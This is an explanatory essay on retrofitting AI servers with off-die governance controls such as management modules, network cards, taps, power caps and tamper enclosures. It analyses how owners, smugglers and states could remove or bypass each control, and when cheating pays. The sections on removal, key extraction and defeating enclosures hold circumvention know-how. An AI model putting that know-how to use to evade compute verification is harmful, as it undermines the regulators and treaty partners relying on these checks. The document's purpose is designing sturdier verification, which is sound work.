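# Which Adversaries Could Off-Die AI Governance Retrofits Deter?

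## What an off-die retrofit is and why it is considered

Some proposals would govern AI by putting controls on the specialized hardware it runs on. An off-die retrofit is one such control. It is "off-die" because it sits outside the die, the piece of silicon that does the AI computation, and a "retrofit" because somebody adds it to a server that has already left the factory. It could be a replacement management module, a network card with extra functions, a tap on a cable, a power meter or a seal across the case. The verifier is whoever relies on the control's reports, such as a regulator, a customer, a chip seller or a treaty partner.

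Hardware attracts attention in AI governance because nobody can copy it at will. Data and algorithms spread easily around the world (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*), while chips are physical objects from a supply chain that a few companies dominate. High-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect little else. Many proposals would build controls into chips at the factory, whereas retrofits are meant for chips that people have already bought.

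### Accelerators, servers and clusters

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, which is mostly multiplying big tables of numbers. Most accelerators in use are graphics processing units, or GPUs, that the American company NVIDIA designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei design competing chips.

An accelerator needs electricity, cooling and an ordinary processor to send it work, and a server is the machine that brings these together. The DGX B300, a current server from NVIDIA, holds eight accelerators, two ordinary processors, eight network cards for traffic to other servers, two more network devices for storage and management traffic, and twelve power supplies. It weighs 168 kilograms and draws about 14.5 kilowatts. Other designs fill a whole rack, such as NVIDIA's NVL72, which links 72 accelerators in trays of four.

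A cluster is a group of servers wired together so that they can work on one job. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a design built from units of 64 DGX B300 servers and tested with up to four units, or 256 servers and 2,048 accelerators. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models use many more. Inside a server or an NVL72 rack, accelerators exchange data over very fast direct links. Between servers, the data passes through network cards into a dedicated network. Separate networks connect the servers to storage, the internet and their management computers. The customer owns and manages all of this equipment.

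### The parts around the chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, reviews where a control could attach. Its full design combines a small auditable processor that monitors the accelerator with an enclosure that protects both from tampering. Much of the question is where to put the processor.

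One candidate is the baseboard management controller, a small computer inside the server that lets staff monitor and manage the machine remotely. It runs separately from the operating system and keeps working even when the system is off (CISA, 2023). The controller is usually part of the motherboard, but on the DGX B300 it sits on a plug-in module. Petrie and Aarne think a governance version of this module would be relatively easy to substitute, because the accelerators' performance depends less on it than on other parts. The drawback is that the module sits off the main data path.

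Any job too big for one server, or for one NVL72 rack, has to send data through network cards. Operators already change these cards. Amazon, for example, puts its own in its NVL72 systems. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for an outside developer to modify. They also mention spare expansion slots inside the server, where a new device might be able to read the accelerators' memory directly.

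Other retrofits can be installed outside the server. A meter can measure the server's power draw, and a tap can copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every link that carries information between a data center and the outside world, at sites with around 100,000 accelerators or more. An enclosure or seal can go around a tray, a rack or, at the extreme, the building.

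### Why not wait for new chips

Building the control into the accelerator would usually be more secure than retrofitting it, because signals that stay within a chip are much harder to interfere with and a built-in control can't be left off. Petrie and Aarne accept this, and argue for retrofits mostly because they could be deployed sooner.

They estimate the wait for new chips by adding two periods. They think changing all the leading accelerator designs might take roughly 1 to 4 years. The new chips must then replace the old ones, and for this period they use an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, which suggests that an accelerator generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. The total is 3.7 years (1 + 2.7) to 7.9 years (4 + 3.9) from when the manufacturer starts actively working on the change. If a manufacturer began at the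 end of 2026, the wait would end between the summer of 2030 and the autumn of 2034.

The crowding-out period is this short only because the stock of computing power grows so fast. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At that rate, a fixed stock of old accelerators falls to about a tenth of the total in 2.7 years and about a twenty-fifth in 3.9. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, reaching a tenth would take five and a half years. Crowded-out accelerators would still run, and an actor content with work below the frontier could go on using them.

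Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a similar estimate for controls on the chip: 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to deploy them widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Onni Aarne was an author of both estimates, which weakens the confirmation. Building controls into new chips also requires the chip designers' help. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes thousands of small security blocks spread through the accelerator, acknowledges that this would take substantial work by the leading designers.

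Petrie and Aarne estimate that the quicker route, a retrofit, would take 2 to 4 years "if integration is straightforward". If integration proves difficult, they expect deployment to wait for the accelerator designers, which puts the project back on the slow schedule. Their estimate also covers updates to firmware, the low-level code that runs on the hardware. Updating the accelerator's own firmware is a retrofit but not an off-die one, and it generally needs the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The 2 to 4 years cover only the time until deployment could occur, while the 3.7 to 7.9 years for new chips run until uncontrolled accelerators no longer matter at the frontier. Fitting a device to every server already in service would take additional time, for which they give no figure. Even without that time, the ranges overlap, since the slowest retrofit would take 4 years and the fastest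 new-chip route 3.7.

So the head start is real but smaller and less certain than it looks from the headline numbers. It could be longer for simple devices, because the 2 to 4 years apply to the complete system, including the processor, enclosure and automated checks. A tamper-evident enclosure alone, which shows an inspector whether anybody has interfered with it, could be ready for deployment in 1 to 3 years under a project that Petrie and Aarne propose.

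There is a reasonable argument that retrofits are unnecessary. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), governance does not need universal coverage, because if every new accelerator ships with the ability to prove its identity and state, the ungoverned share declines as new hardware spreads. The growth figures support this view, at least where buyers can get the new chips. But the paper also acknowledges that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity would be outside any hardware regime during the transition, and whether that is tolerable depends on what one fears may happen during those years. The argument is weakest for countries that US export rules bar from buying NVIDIA's newest generation. New accelerators with built-in controls may never displace the old stock there, and Petrie and Aarne say retrofitting could be especially important in this case.

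Besides speed, trust is a reason to consider an off-die device. A verifier may distrust the accelerator itself, for instance because a rival state's company designed it, and a separate device can be simpler and easier to inspect than a whole AI chip. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge that off-chip devices could be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. They caution that the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip, which is no longer a pure retrofit, and that both on-chip and off-chip methods will probably remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress.

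### A server, a screwdriver and time

Retrofits are possible because technicians can add parts to a finished server, but this also makes them weak, since technicians can generally remove those parts too. The person the control is meant to constrain usually has the server on site, has ordinary tools and is not being watched.

Replacing off-die parts in a server can take few tools and steps, as NVIDIA's instructions show. In its service manual for the DGX B300, NVIDIA (2025) lists the module that carries the management controller among the parts a customer may replace. The technician slides out the motherboard tray, removes a neighboring bay, releases a latch and pulls out the module, then installs the new one by reversing these steps and updates the firmware. The recommended tools for all the manual's procedures include two Phillips screwdrivers, two Torx screwdrivers, a laptop and masking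 tape. For the older H100 and H200 servers, NVIDIA lets customers replace network cards, power supplies and even the trusted platform module, a security chip that stores cryptographic keys. NVIDIA does tell customers to use only the replacements it supplies, but it backs this instruction with terms and conditions, which matter most to customers who want to keep its support.

Server makers have good reason to design for easy repair. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 accelerators, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. Honest operators of large clusters routinely open servers, so a control that forbade opening the case would hinder them too.

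An accelerator will often run normally without the meter, tap or seal placed next to it, unless a further link (a binding) makes it unusable or visibly changed when the two are separated. Consumer electronics can therefore be a misleading comparison. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points to the iPhone, where hardware security keeps unauthorized applications off the device, but the iPhone's owner cannot remove that protection and keep a working phone. CNAS also warns that commercial mechanisms of this kind are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

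How much the weakness matters depends on who holds the screwdriver. Four actors cover most of the cases that policymakers worry about:

- A compliant cloud company rents out accelerators, means to follow the rules and wants records that customers or regulators can check.
- A smuggler or reseller moves accelerators to a buyer or country that the rules exclude.
- A data-center owner who means to cheat keeps the equipment in place, professes compliance and runs forbidden work in secret.
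- A host state, the government with power over the ground where a data center stands, can seize the facility and use it openly.

The compliant cloud is an adversary only in a weak sense. It has the same access as the other adversaries, but its business depends on others trusting its records, so the practical risks are a careless technician, a dishonest employee or a later decision to stop complying. Calling it compliant assumes good intentions, which a regulator cannot confirm from the company's public statements. Petrie and Aarne treat AI developers under domestic regulation as actors who might cheat if they expected to escape detection.

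### Recording, detecting and blocking

Proposals for AI hardware often use "control" for devices that do quite different jobs: recording, detecting and blocking. In a delivery truck, a device that logs the truck's speed is recording. A manager who reads the log, or a program that compares it with the speed limit and raises an alarm, is detecting. A governor that stops the truck from going above 60 miles an hour is blocking. The log affects a driver only if the driver expects somebody to read it and act on it. Disconnecting the log leaves a gap that a manager might notice, while disconnecting the governor lets the driver go faster.

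Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and O'Gara and colleagues separate mechanisms that give outsiders visibility from those that enforce rules. These categories do not match the truck example exactly, but in practice they also separate devices that produce information from devices that stop something.

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose hashes the data entering and leaving the data center, producing short fingerprints that would change if anyone altered the data. The verifier keeps the fingerprints, and the owner keeps the data. To detect misreporting, the verifier later picks fingerprints at random and demands the data behind them, which a trusted facility checks against the computations the owner declared. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 −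 *p*)^*k*, so 3,200 challenges would expose misreporting of one record in a thousand about 96 percent of the time. The gateway does not halt forbidden computations. Its designers say they aim to make it infeasible to get the results out secretly through the tapped wires, and they leave it to others to check the site for hidden connections.

Offline licensing, as CNAS describes it, is built into the chip and blocks unlicensed use. The accelerator needs a valid license to operate, uses up the license as it computes, and slows down or stops when the license runs out. An off-die device can block use only if the accelerator depends on that device for something. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer to make the modified network card the only route by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, with a secure enclosure to keep the owner from creating another route.

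## Describe the control and ask what happens when it is removed

The first step in judging a proposed retrofit is to write a short, plain specification of it. Proposals often describe a device by its purpose, such as "compliance module", which gives little idea of how it would affect the person who owns the server. Five questions get closer to that:

- What does the control observe?
- What can it stop?
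- Who holds its keys?
- How does it report?
- What does the accelerator do once the control is gone?

### What the answers should contain

A control's location determines what it can observe. Petrie and Aarne list five possible sources of data: the accelerator's memory, the instructions it receives, network traffic, its built-in performance counters and its power use. A device that reads memory could help check claims about a model's architecture, while a power reading gives only a rough indication of the kind of work in progress. They add that how far to trust a reading depends on whether the device takes it inside a protected enclosure and how much it relies on parts that are vulnerable or hard to audit. The specification should therefore include where each measurement is taken, such as whether power readings come from the server's own sensors or the verifier's meter.

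Many controls cannot stop anything. This does not necessarily rule out a proposal, since a customer or regulator may only want a record. If a control can stop something, the specification should identify what it acts on (a job, a server, or the links between servers) and whether it stops that unit or only slows it.

A key here is a secret number that lets a device sign reports or unlock data. Anyone with the key that signs a control's reports can forge them, and anyone with the key that approves its software can change what the control does. Different parties may hold these keys. Petrie and Aarne's design would accept new software only if enough members of an agreed group approved it, which under a treaty might mean several governments. If the owner holds all the keys, the verifier still has to trust the owner.

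A control may keep a log, send messages on a schedule, answer requests or leave a physical trace for an inspector. A verifier who expects a message every hour can notice when one is missing, but removal may go unnoticed for months if the verifier collects a log once a year.

Removing a control can mean leaving its slot empty or replacing it with a standard part, and both cases need to be considered. A server that won't start with an empty slot may run normally with a standard part. In that case the control constrains the owner only as long as the owner chooses to keep it.

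### Six kinds of retrofit

The table applies the five questions to six kinds of retrofit. The last column assumes that nobody has added a binding between the accelerator and the control.

| Retrofit | Observes | Can stop | Who holds the keys | Reports through | Accelerator once it is gone, without binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management-controller module | Power, temperature, parts list, event logs | The whole server; can also cap its power | Whoever signs the module's firmware; the owner has the login | Management network | Runs normally with a standard module |
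| Network card or data processing unit | Data moving between servers, possibly accelerator memory | Traffic between servers | Whoever sets up the card | Signed records | Runs alone in its server, or in a cluster with ordinary cards |
| Passive network tap | A copy of the traffic on the tapped cable | Nothing | No shared key needed | A stream of fingerprints | Runs normally |
| Power meter or cap | Electricity use | Meter: nothing. Cap: slows the accelerator | Whoever administers the device | Readings, or nothing | Runs normally, up to the next-lowest limit |
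| Location-reporting software | Message delays, identity, configuration | Nothing | The accelerator's manufacturer controls the signing system; the owner controls the software | Messages over the internet | Runs normally |
| Seal or enclosure | Whether somebody has opened it | Simple seal: nothing | Simple seal: nobody. Electronic enclosure: its own circuits | Inspection, or a regular signal | Runs normally |

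Management modules score well on the first two questions. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* shows that the controller in a DGX B300 can report temperatures, power, components and event logs, cap power use, and turn the server on or off. Outsiders can build these modules without much help from the accelerator's designer. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023), the controller has been moving from the motherboard to a separate card, partly because this saves money. Cloudflare's motherboard needs at least 14 layers of circuitry to carry fast signals, while the controller's circuits need only 8 or 10. The card has a standard interface, so operators can upgrade it separately. The engineering company Antmicro (2025) has launched an open-source design for such a card, with a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure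 after manufacture.

Retrofits that are easy to fit tend to be easy to remove. Petrie and Aarne also warn that management modules may be easier to feed false readings because they are off the main data path. The accelerator's work does not pass through the module, which relies on other parts of the server for its information.

A network card is better placed, because the data of any large job passes through it. Some cards, often sold as data processing units, have general-purpose processors that could run a control's software. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which each card encrypts outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it, which would limit how many accelerators can work together. The encryption seems to need little computing. An H100 accelerator can send about 128 billion bytes a second towards the wider network, and encrypting a byte takes roughly 75 operations, which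 adds up to about 0.5 percent of the accelerator's 1.98 quadrillion operations a second. The organizational difficulty would be greater, since the biggest cloud companies already have their own network protocols and encryption hardware.

Even so, the scheme limits only servers that still have controlled cards. A DGX server with no network card can run any job that fits on its eight accelerators, and servers with ordinary cards can form a cluster that the scheme doesn't limit.

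A passive tap on an optical cable uses a splitter to divert some of the light, so it can copy traffic but not block it. In the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, another splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives. Each side can then check the other's equipment without having to trust a processor that the other controls. This is the best answer among the six to the question about keys, but it does not affect what the accelerator does after someone disconnects the tap.

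Power meters reveal much less. Ansari notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the false-positive rate of a power-based detector. Meters are better at showing how large a job could be. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is about what ten DGX B300 servers draw. A meter could rule out a similar job in a building that never draws more than 50 kilowatts, but the same job would be hard to pick out at a site with several hundred servers.

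A cap does more than a meter because it slows the accelerator down. NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping* explains that limits on an accelerator's power can come from its firmware, from a tool that users run on the server, or from outside the operating system through a management channel. The accelerator applies the lowest limit. In NVIDIA's example, the limit falls from its default of 700 watts to 562 after an operator caps the power of the whole server. A governance cap could use the same management channel, and it would hold at 562 watts even if a user asked for 700. If the owner replaced the module that set the cap, and nothing else limited the accelerator, the limit would return to 700.

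Location-reporting software needs no new hardware. NVIDIA's free Fleet Intelligence service runs a small program on each server that sends data about power, temperature, errors and configuration to NVIDIA's cloud. Before the service's release, TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the program would also estimate a server's location from the time messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers. For integrity checks, the accelerator produces an attestation, which is a description of its own state signed using a certificate on the device, and NVIDIA compares this with the expected values daily or on demand.

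An owner without the device's secret key can't forge an attestation, but can choose not to run the program that sends it. NVIDIA describes the software as opt-in and customer-installed. The service also offers attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but can't attest to its integrity, a gap that matters particularly for retrofits.

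### Three outcomes of removal

When an owner removes a control, either nothing changes, the verifier notices silence, or the accelerator stops.

"Nothing changes" means the accelerator runs at least as well as before and nobody outside the building has reason to ask questions. Clear examples are a power cap that sends no reports and a network speed limit set in equipment the owner manages. Such controls constrain only an owner who leaves them in place. They can still help an honest company stop an employee from accidentally exceeding an agreed limit, but it would be a mistake to count them as restrictions on the company itself.

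If the control was sending signals that the verifier expected, the verifier can notice when they stop. For enclosures, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal and that somebody investigate any that miss one. The verifier would need a list of the devices that should be reporting, because nobody would notice a missing signal from an accelerator whose owner never enrolled it.

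Reports can also stop because hardware fails. From Meta's Llama 3 training run, Cankaya and colleagues derive a rate of about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours. A cluster of 2,048 accelerators runs for that many accelerator-hours in about a day. If each failure interrupted a control's reports, the verifier would have to investigate roughly one innocent interruption a day from that cluster alone. A verifier that stops investigating them loses most of the control's benefit, because the accelerator keeps computing while reports are missing. The pressure on the owner comes entirely from what the verifier does next, such as demanding an explanation, sending an inspector or cutting off future sales.

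A broken seal leads to the same outcome more slowly, because it sends no message and the verifier finds out at the next inspection. If inspections happen every three months, an owner could have up to three months of unrestricted use first.

The accelerator stops only if removing the control takes away something it needs.

### Binding

An accelerator needs electricity, cooling, firmware, and a supply of instructions and data. A meter, tap or simple seal supplies none of these, so removing one can't interrupt a computation, however good its cryptography is. A power cap built into the electricity supply does provide something the accelerator needs, but an ordinary power supply can replace it. Removing a control interrupts computation only if the accelerator depends on something that only the control can provide, and creating that dependence is called binding.

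The network-card design from the previous section does this with data, since removing the card leaves the accelerator without data to process. The design also needs its enclosure, because without it an ordinary card would work just as well.

Another way is to make components check each other, which O'Gara and colleagues call component pairing. Parts compare identifiers and work only in combinations the manufacturer approved. They suggest it in response to 2023 reports of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for data-center use. An accelerator paired with its network card or management module would not work with a standard replacement for that part.

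An accelerator can also be stopped by a lack of permission to run. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to modify the firmware of existing accelerators so that they need occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. The authorization could depend on auditors having received evidence of compliant use. An accelerator that stopped reporting would then be unable to run once its current authorization expired, without anybody visiting the site.

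The last kind of binding uses a secret that the accelerator needs to start. O'Gara and colleagues describe an enclosure that erases this secret if opened. They note that some commercial hardware security modules, which banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys, already erase their keys this way. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting either the firmware or values tuned for the accelerator. They see a weakness in relying on shared firmware, because a single leak from the manufacturer could undo the binding on every device that uses it. A secret unique to each accelerator would be better.

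Most of these options require changes to the accelerator's firmware or the cooperation of whoever makes its parts. That company need not be the accelerator's designer, since several manufacturers supply components for each board, but someone with signing authority has to take part. This requirement reduces the time that retrofits save over new chips. A tap, meter or seal keeps most of that advantage but does not stop the accelerator. The estimate of 2 to 4 years for a retrofit assumes straightforward integration, and binding is probably the hardest part to integrate. Embedded off-switches avoid this difficulty by putting the dependence inside the chip, but they require waiting for new chips.

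An option that is easier to design is an enclosure containing charged capacitors that destroy critical parts of the accelerator with a voltage surge when somebody breaks in. Petrie and Aarne think this suits retrofitting because it requires no change to the accelerator's main die. It would also do the most harm of any option if it went off by mistake.

### Seals and enclosures

Many proposals use the words "tamper-proof" and "tamper-resistant", but the distinction between tamper-evident and tamper-responsive protection is more useful for predicting what happens after removal. Tamper-evident protection only leaves a trace for an inspector, while tamper-responsive protection (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent") reacts when it detects interference, for example by deleting keys.

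Tamper-evident enclosures are probably faster and simpler to build, since they need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne consider them sufficient for checking past use, if inspectors can get to the accelerators and nobody needs to prevent misuse immediately. They note that inspectors already monitor nuclear material with seals and round-the-clock cameras, and that data centers typically have cameras. Some older seals can apparently be broken, but someone cheating would have to interfere with a large share of a data center's accelerators to gain much, and Petrie and Aarne think that would be hard to hide.

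Tamper-responsive enclosures monitor themselves continuously. One design runs a fine conducting mesh through the walls and measures its electrical properties, which change if somebody cuts the mesh. Another sends radio waves around the inside and detects changes in how they reflect. These sensors need a battery to keep working when the server has no power, including during shipping. Alternatively, the enclosure can generate a key from tiny manufacturing irregularities in its wall, so that damage to the wall destroys the key. This needs no battery, but producing the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in closer to milliseconds. Some designs combine both approaches.

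The response to detected tampering depends on its purpose. To protect confidential data, the device need only erase the data and keys and have a way to alert the verifier, so that nobody trusts it again. To prevent future forbidden use, Petrie and Aarne argue that tampering must permanently disable the accelerator before the intruder can disable the control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the companion to their report, suggests that exporters could require this permanent disabling for accelerators in untrusted jurisdictions. It also says that no existing standard for tamper protection suits AI chips.

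The closest precedents are small cryptographic devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken them, although an older IBM model had been broken. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation-state could probably get through the best current enclosures, and they found the cost per device hard to estimate. In a hiring post for TamperSec, a company developing enclosures for AI hardware, jonathan h writes that its product prevents even nanometer-scale modifications to AI chips, but a job advertisement is weak evidence for that.

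AI accelerators are much harder to enclose than these devices because they produce so much heat. A single NVIDIA B200 can give off up to 1,200 watts. A protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate must be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the layer goes around both, air or liquid has to cross it. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight line of sight into the enclosure, or keeping the inner liquid in a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. Both ideas still need development, and O'Gara and colleagues likewise expect that adapting existing enclosures may take substantial work.

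Repairs are also a bigger problem for larger enclosures. A large enclosure is quicker to design, especially if it matches a standard tray or rack, but it contains more parts that can fail, and for security it is better never to open it. At one failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours, a sealed server with eight accelerators would have a failure about every nine months, and a sealed NVL72 rack about every four weeks. These estimates may be somewhat pessimistic, because they count every unexpected interruption in Meta's run as a hardware failure, though some had other causes. Not every failure requires opening the case. Operators could seal in spare accelerators and carry on when a few fail. This is easier in the NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in the grid layout of Google's chips, where one dead device complicates data routing.

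False alarms add to the cost, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate could disrupt training across thousands of chips. Suppose each server's enclosure gives a false alarm once every ten years on average. A cluster of 256 servers would have about 26 a year, or one every two weeks. With tamper-evident seals, each alarm would lead to an inspection and perhaps an awkward conversation. If the enclosures destroyed the accelerators instead, the owner would lose about a tenth of the cluster every year, far more than the 1 or 2 percent of extra cost that Petrie and Aarne roughly guess developers would tolerate in ordinary circumstances. Erasing a key that the manufacturer can reissue would be much cheaper than destroying the hardware, but after each alarm somebody would have to decide whether the owner should get a new key.

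## Describe the adversary and estimate whether cheating pays

The same power meter can deter one owner but not another. A listed company with government contracts has a lot to lose if an inspector finds the meter bypassed, while a trading firm registered last month that owns nothing except the rack has very little. So after describing the control, an evaluator has to describe the owner and estimate whether that owner would gain more than it would lose by cheating.

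### What to find out about the actor

A description of the adversary should start with who has physical access to the server. Petrie and Aarne distinguish developers who run their own data centers from developers who use accelerators remotely through a cloud provider. A remote customer can write deceptive software but cannot unplug a management module, so even a loosely attached control may work against that customer, provided nobody on the cloud provider's staff helps.

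The next question is whether the actor needs secrecy, from whom, and for how long. A smuggler may need it only until the buyer has paid and the servers have left the country, while a government breaking a treaty may need it for a whole training run. Secrecy also limits how many people can help. Petrie and Aarne expect a company evading domestic rules to rely on a few trusted employees, because any employee might blow the whistle, whereas a state might involve hundreds of specialists. In their example of corporate deception, dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. If 30 people know a secret and each has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 26 percent, even if no device on a server detects anything.

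The gain from cheating is the value of cheating minus the value of complying. If a forbidden job would earn 30 million dollars on servers that could earn 10 million from permitted work, the gain is 20 million.

The actor's money, skilled people and time determine which attacks are possible. A lack of in-house skill is weaker protection than it seems, because a company could buy information about a firmware vulnerability from somebody else, as Petrie and Aarne point out.

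Exposure to punishment depends on what a court, regulator or customer can take away. CNAS (2024) warned that shell companies can get around export controls. The people behind a shell company can close it and open another, so the profile should describe those people and what they own within the verifier's reach, as well as the company on the invoice.

The last item is dependence on future supplies, repairs and software. A supplier can impose a loss on a cheater without going to court by refusing to sell to it. Judging by Meta's training run, a cluster of 2,048 accelerators would have roughly 300 hardware failures a year. Not all of them would require new parts, but an owner who couldn't get spares would eventually have to take parts from some servers to keep others running. A frontier developer also needs newer chips every few years. An adversary who needs the cluster for only one job is much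 less dependent on suppliers, and a buyer of smuggled servers has probably given up official support already.

These answers can change, so the profile needs rechecking when a company changes owners, runs short of money or comes under a different government.

### Three ways of sorting adversaries

In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne and two colleagues consider three contexts for deploying a control: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. They call anyone trying to get around a mechanism an "adversary", including an ordinary company evading a regulation. Like Petrie and Aarne, they think tamper-evident hardware may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

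Sorting adversaries by openness is useful for judging a seal, because a broken seal only worries an owner who minds an inspector finding it. But it puts a two-person resale business in the same category as a government with its own semiconductor laboratories, since both can act openly and are outside the verifier's reach. A decent enclosure might defeat the resellers but only delay the government.

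Cryptography has a precise definition of a covert adversary. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies parties who distrust each other but want to compute a joint result from their private data. Cryptographers had mostly assumed that such parties were either "semi-honest", following the procedure while trying to learn more than they should, or "malicious", willing to do anything. Protection against malicious parties was often too inefficient to use. Aumann and Lindell add a party in between, who will cheat in any way available but does not want the others to find out.

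They measure protection with the deterrence factor ε, a number between 0 and 1. If a strategy would cheat successfully with probability *q*, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × *q*. In one of their protocols, a party sends several scrambled copies of a computation and the other party opens all but one to check them. With three copies, and a second safety setting also at three, ε is one half. Raising both to ten gives about nine tenths. The designer can therefore choose how much computation to use for detection.

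This model mostly leaves out what happens after detection. In one version of the definition, an imaginary trusted party announces who cheated, but no such party exists in a data center. The definition also doesn't cover how much physical work the cheating takes or how much the cheater minds being named.

Ansari sorts adversaries by capability instead. Commercial actors mostly attack through software, for instance by modifying poorly protected firmware or disguising a workload. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions could also extract keys by measuring a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage as it checks a license. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits with an ion beam. Ansari aims to make evasion cost more than compliance for commercial and non-state actors, and to make sure that states leave evidence if they cheat.

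Ansari designed these tiers for mechanisms built into chips, and they fit retrofits less well. All three groups can remove a loose power meter with a screwdriver, so the tiers matter only if a binding or enclosure makes removal difficult. The commercial tier also includes both listed companies and month-old trading firms, which have very different amounts to lose. Evidence against a state has an effect only if that state cares who sees it.

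Secrecy and capability are separate axes, and a profile needs both:

| | Modest capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| Needs secrecy | A company running forbidden jobs on its own servers | A government secretly breaking a treaty it claims to keep |
| Does not need secrecy | A reseller beyond the verifier's reach | A government that openly seizes a data center |

Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues that imperfect security can be enough against a very capable opponent. People tend to assume that such an opponent calls for perfect security, which makes the top right corner the easiest to overlook. The paper assumes the worst case for capability, a government colluding with all its domestic companies and with the most advanced hacking skills in the world, but it also assumes that this government wants to stay hidden. Unlike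 an open attacker, which can try as often as it likes by any method, a covert one has to get past every layer of detection every time, so a verifier who checks random samples needs to catch it only once.

In the bottom left corner the priorities are reversed, because a moderately strong lock might stop a reseller nobody can reach altogether, while even an excellent alarm has little effect.

The axes are separate but related, because an actor that gives up secrecy can use more of the capability it already has. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of experts to find flaws, while a state working in secret might risk assigning only hundreds.

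### When cheating stops paying

Whether cheating pays can be put as a small calculation with five quantities:

- *G* is the gain from cheating, compared with complying.
- *C* is the cost of defeating the control.
- *L* is the loss the actor suffers if the verifier catches it, such as a fine or a lost supplier.
- *p* is the chance that the verifier catches it.
- *k* is the share of the gain the actor keeps after getting caught, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

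The *k* term matters because a cheater can keep some gains after being caught. Aumann and Lindell make the same point about bank robbery, which the law deters less well if convicted robbers keep the money. In the strongest of their three definitions, a cheater who gets caught learns nothing.

Count compliance as zero. A cheater who gets away with it ends up with *G* − *C*, and one who gets caught ends up with *kG* − *C* − *L*. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives the expected payoff of cheating:

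(1 − *p*)(*G* − *C*) + *p*(*kG* − *C* − *L*) = *G* − *C* − *p*((1 − *k*)*G* + *L*)

Cheating is a losing bet when this is below zero, which means when

*p* × ((1 − *k*)*G* + *L*) > *G* − *C*

The right side is the actor's gain if nobody notices. The bracket on the left is what the actor loses if caught, which is the confiscated part of the gain plus the penalty. Dividing the right side by the bracket gives the break-even chance of detection.

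Two extreme cases need no estimate of *p*. If defeating the control costs more than the gain, cheating loses money even with no chance of detection. If the part of the gain the actor keeps, *kG*, is larger than *C* + *L*, cheating pays even when detection is certain.

Cankaya gives a simpler version of the rule, in which the likelihood of detection times the cost of getting caught must exceed the expected gain. This works as a summary if "the cost of getting caught" includes the confiscated gain. Counting only the fine would suggest that small fines never deter, but they can when the authorities also seize the proceeds.

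### Three actors, with invented numbers

Amounts in the cases below are in millions of dollars, and *C* is 1 throughout. The figures are illustrations chosen to show how differently the same control can work. The last three columns give the expected payoff of cheating at different chances of detection.

| Actor | *G* | *L* | *k* | Break-even *p* | Payoff at *p* = 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
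| Exposed firm | 20 | 100 | 0 | 16% | 7 | −41 | −89 |
| Disposable shell company | 20 | 2 | 0 | 86% | 16.8 | 8 | −0.8 |
| State that keeps the gain | 500 | 100 | 1 | None | 489 | 449 | 409 |

The exposed firm breaks even on cheating when the chance of detection is 19/120, or about 16 percent. It stands to lose six times what it could gain, so a mediocre control is enough to deter it. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 20 percent changes its best choice from cheating to complying. Any further increase only adds a margin for error in the estimates.

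Here *p* is the chance of detection over the whole period of cheating, rather than at any one inspection. If the firm cheats for a year and the chance of detection is the same every month, about 1.4 percent a month is enough to reach 16 percent. The shell company would need about 15 percent a month.

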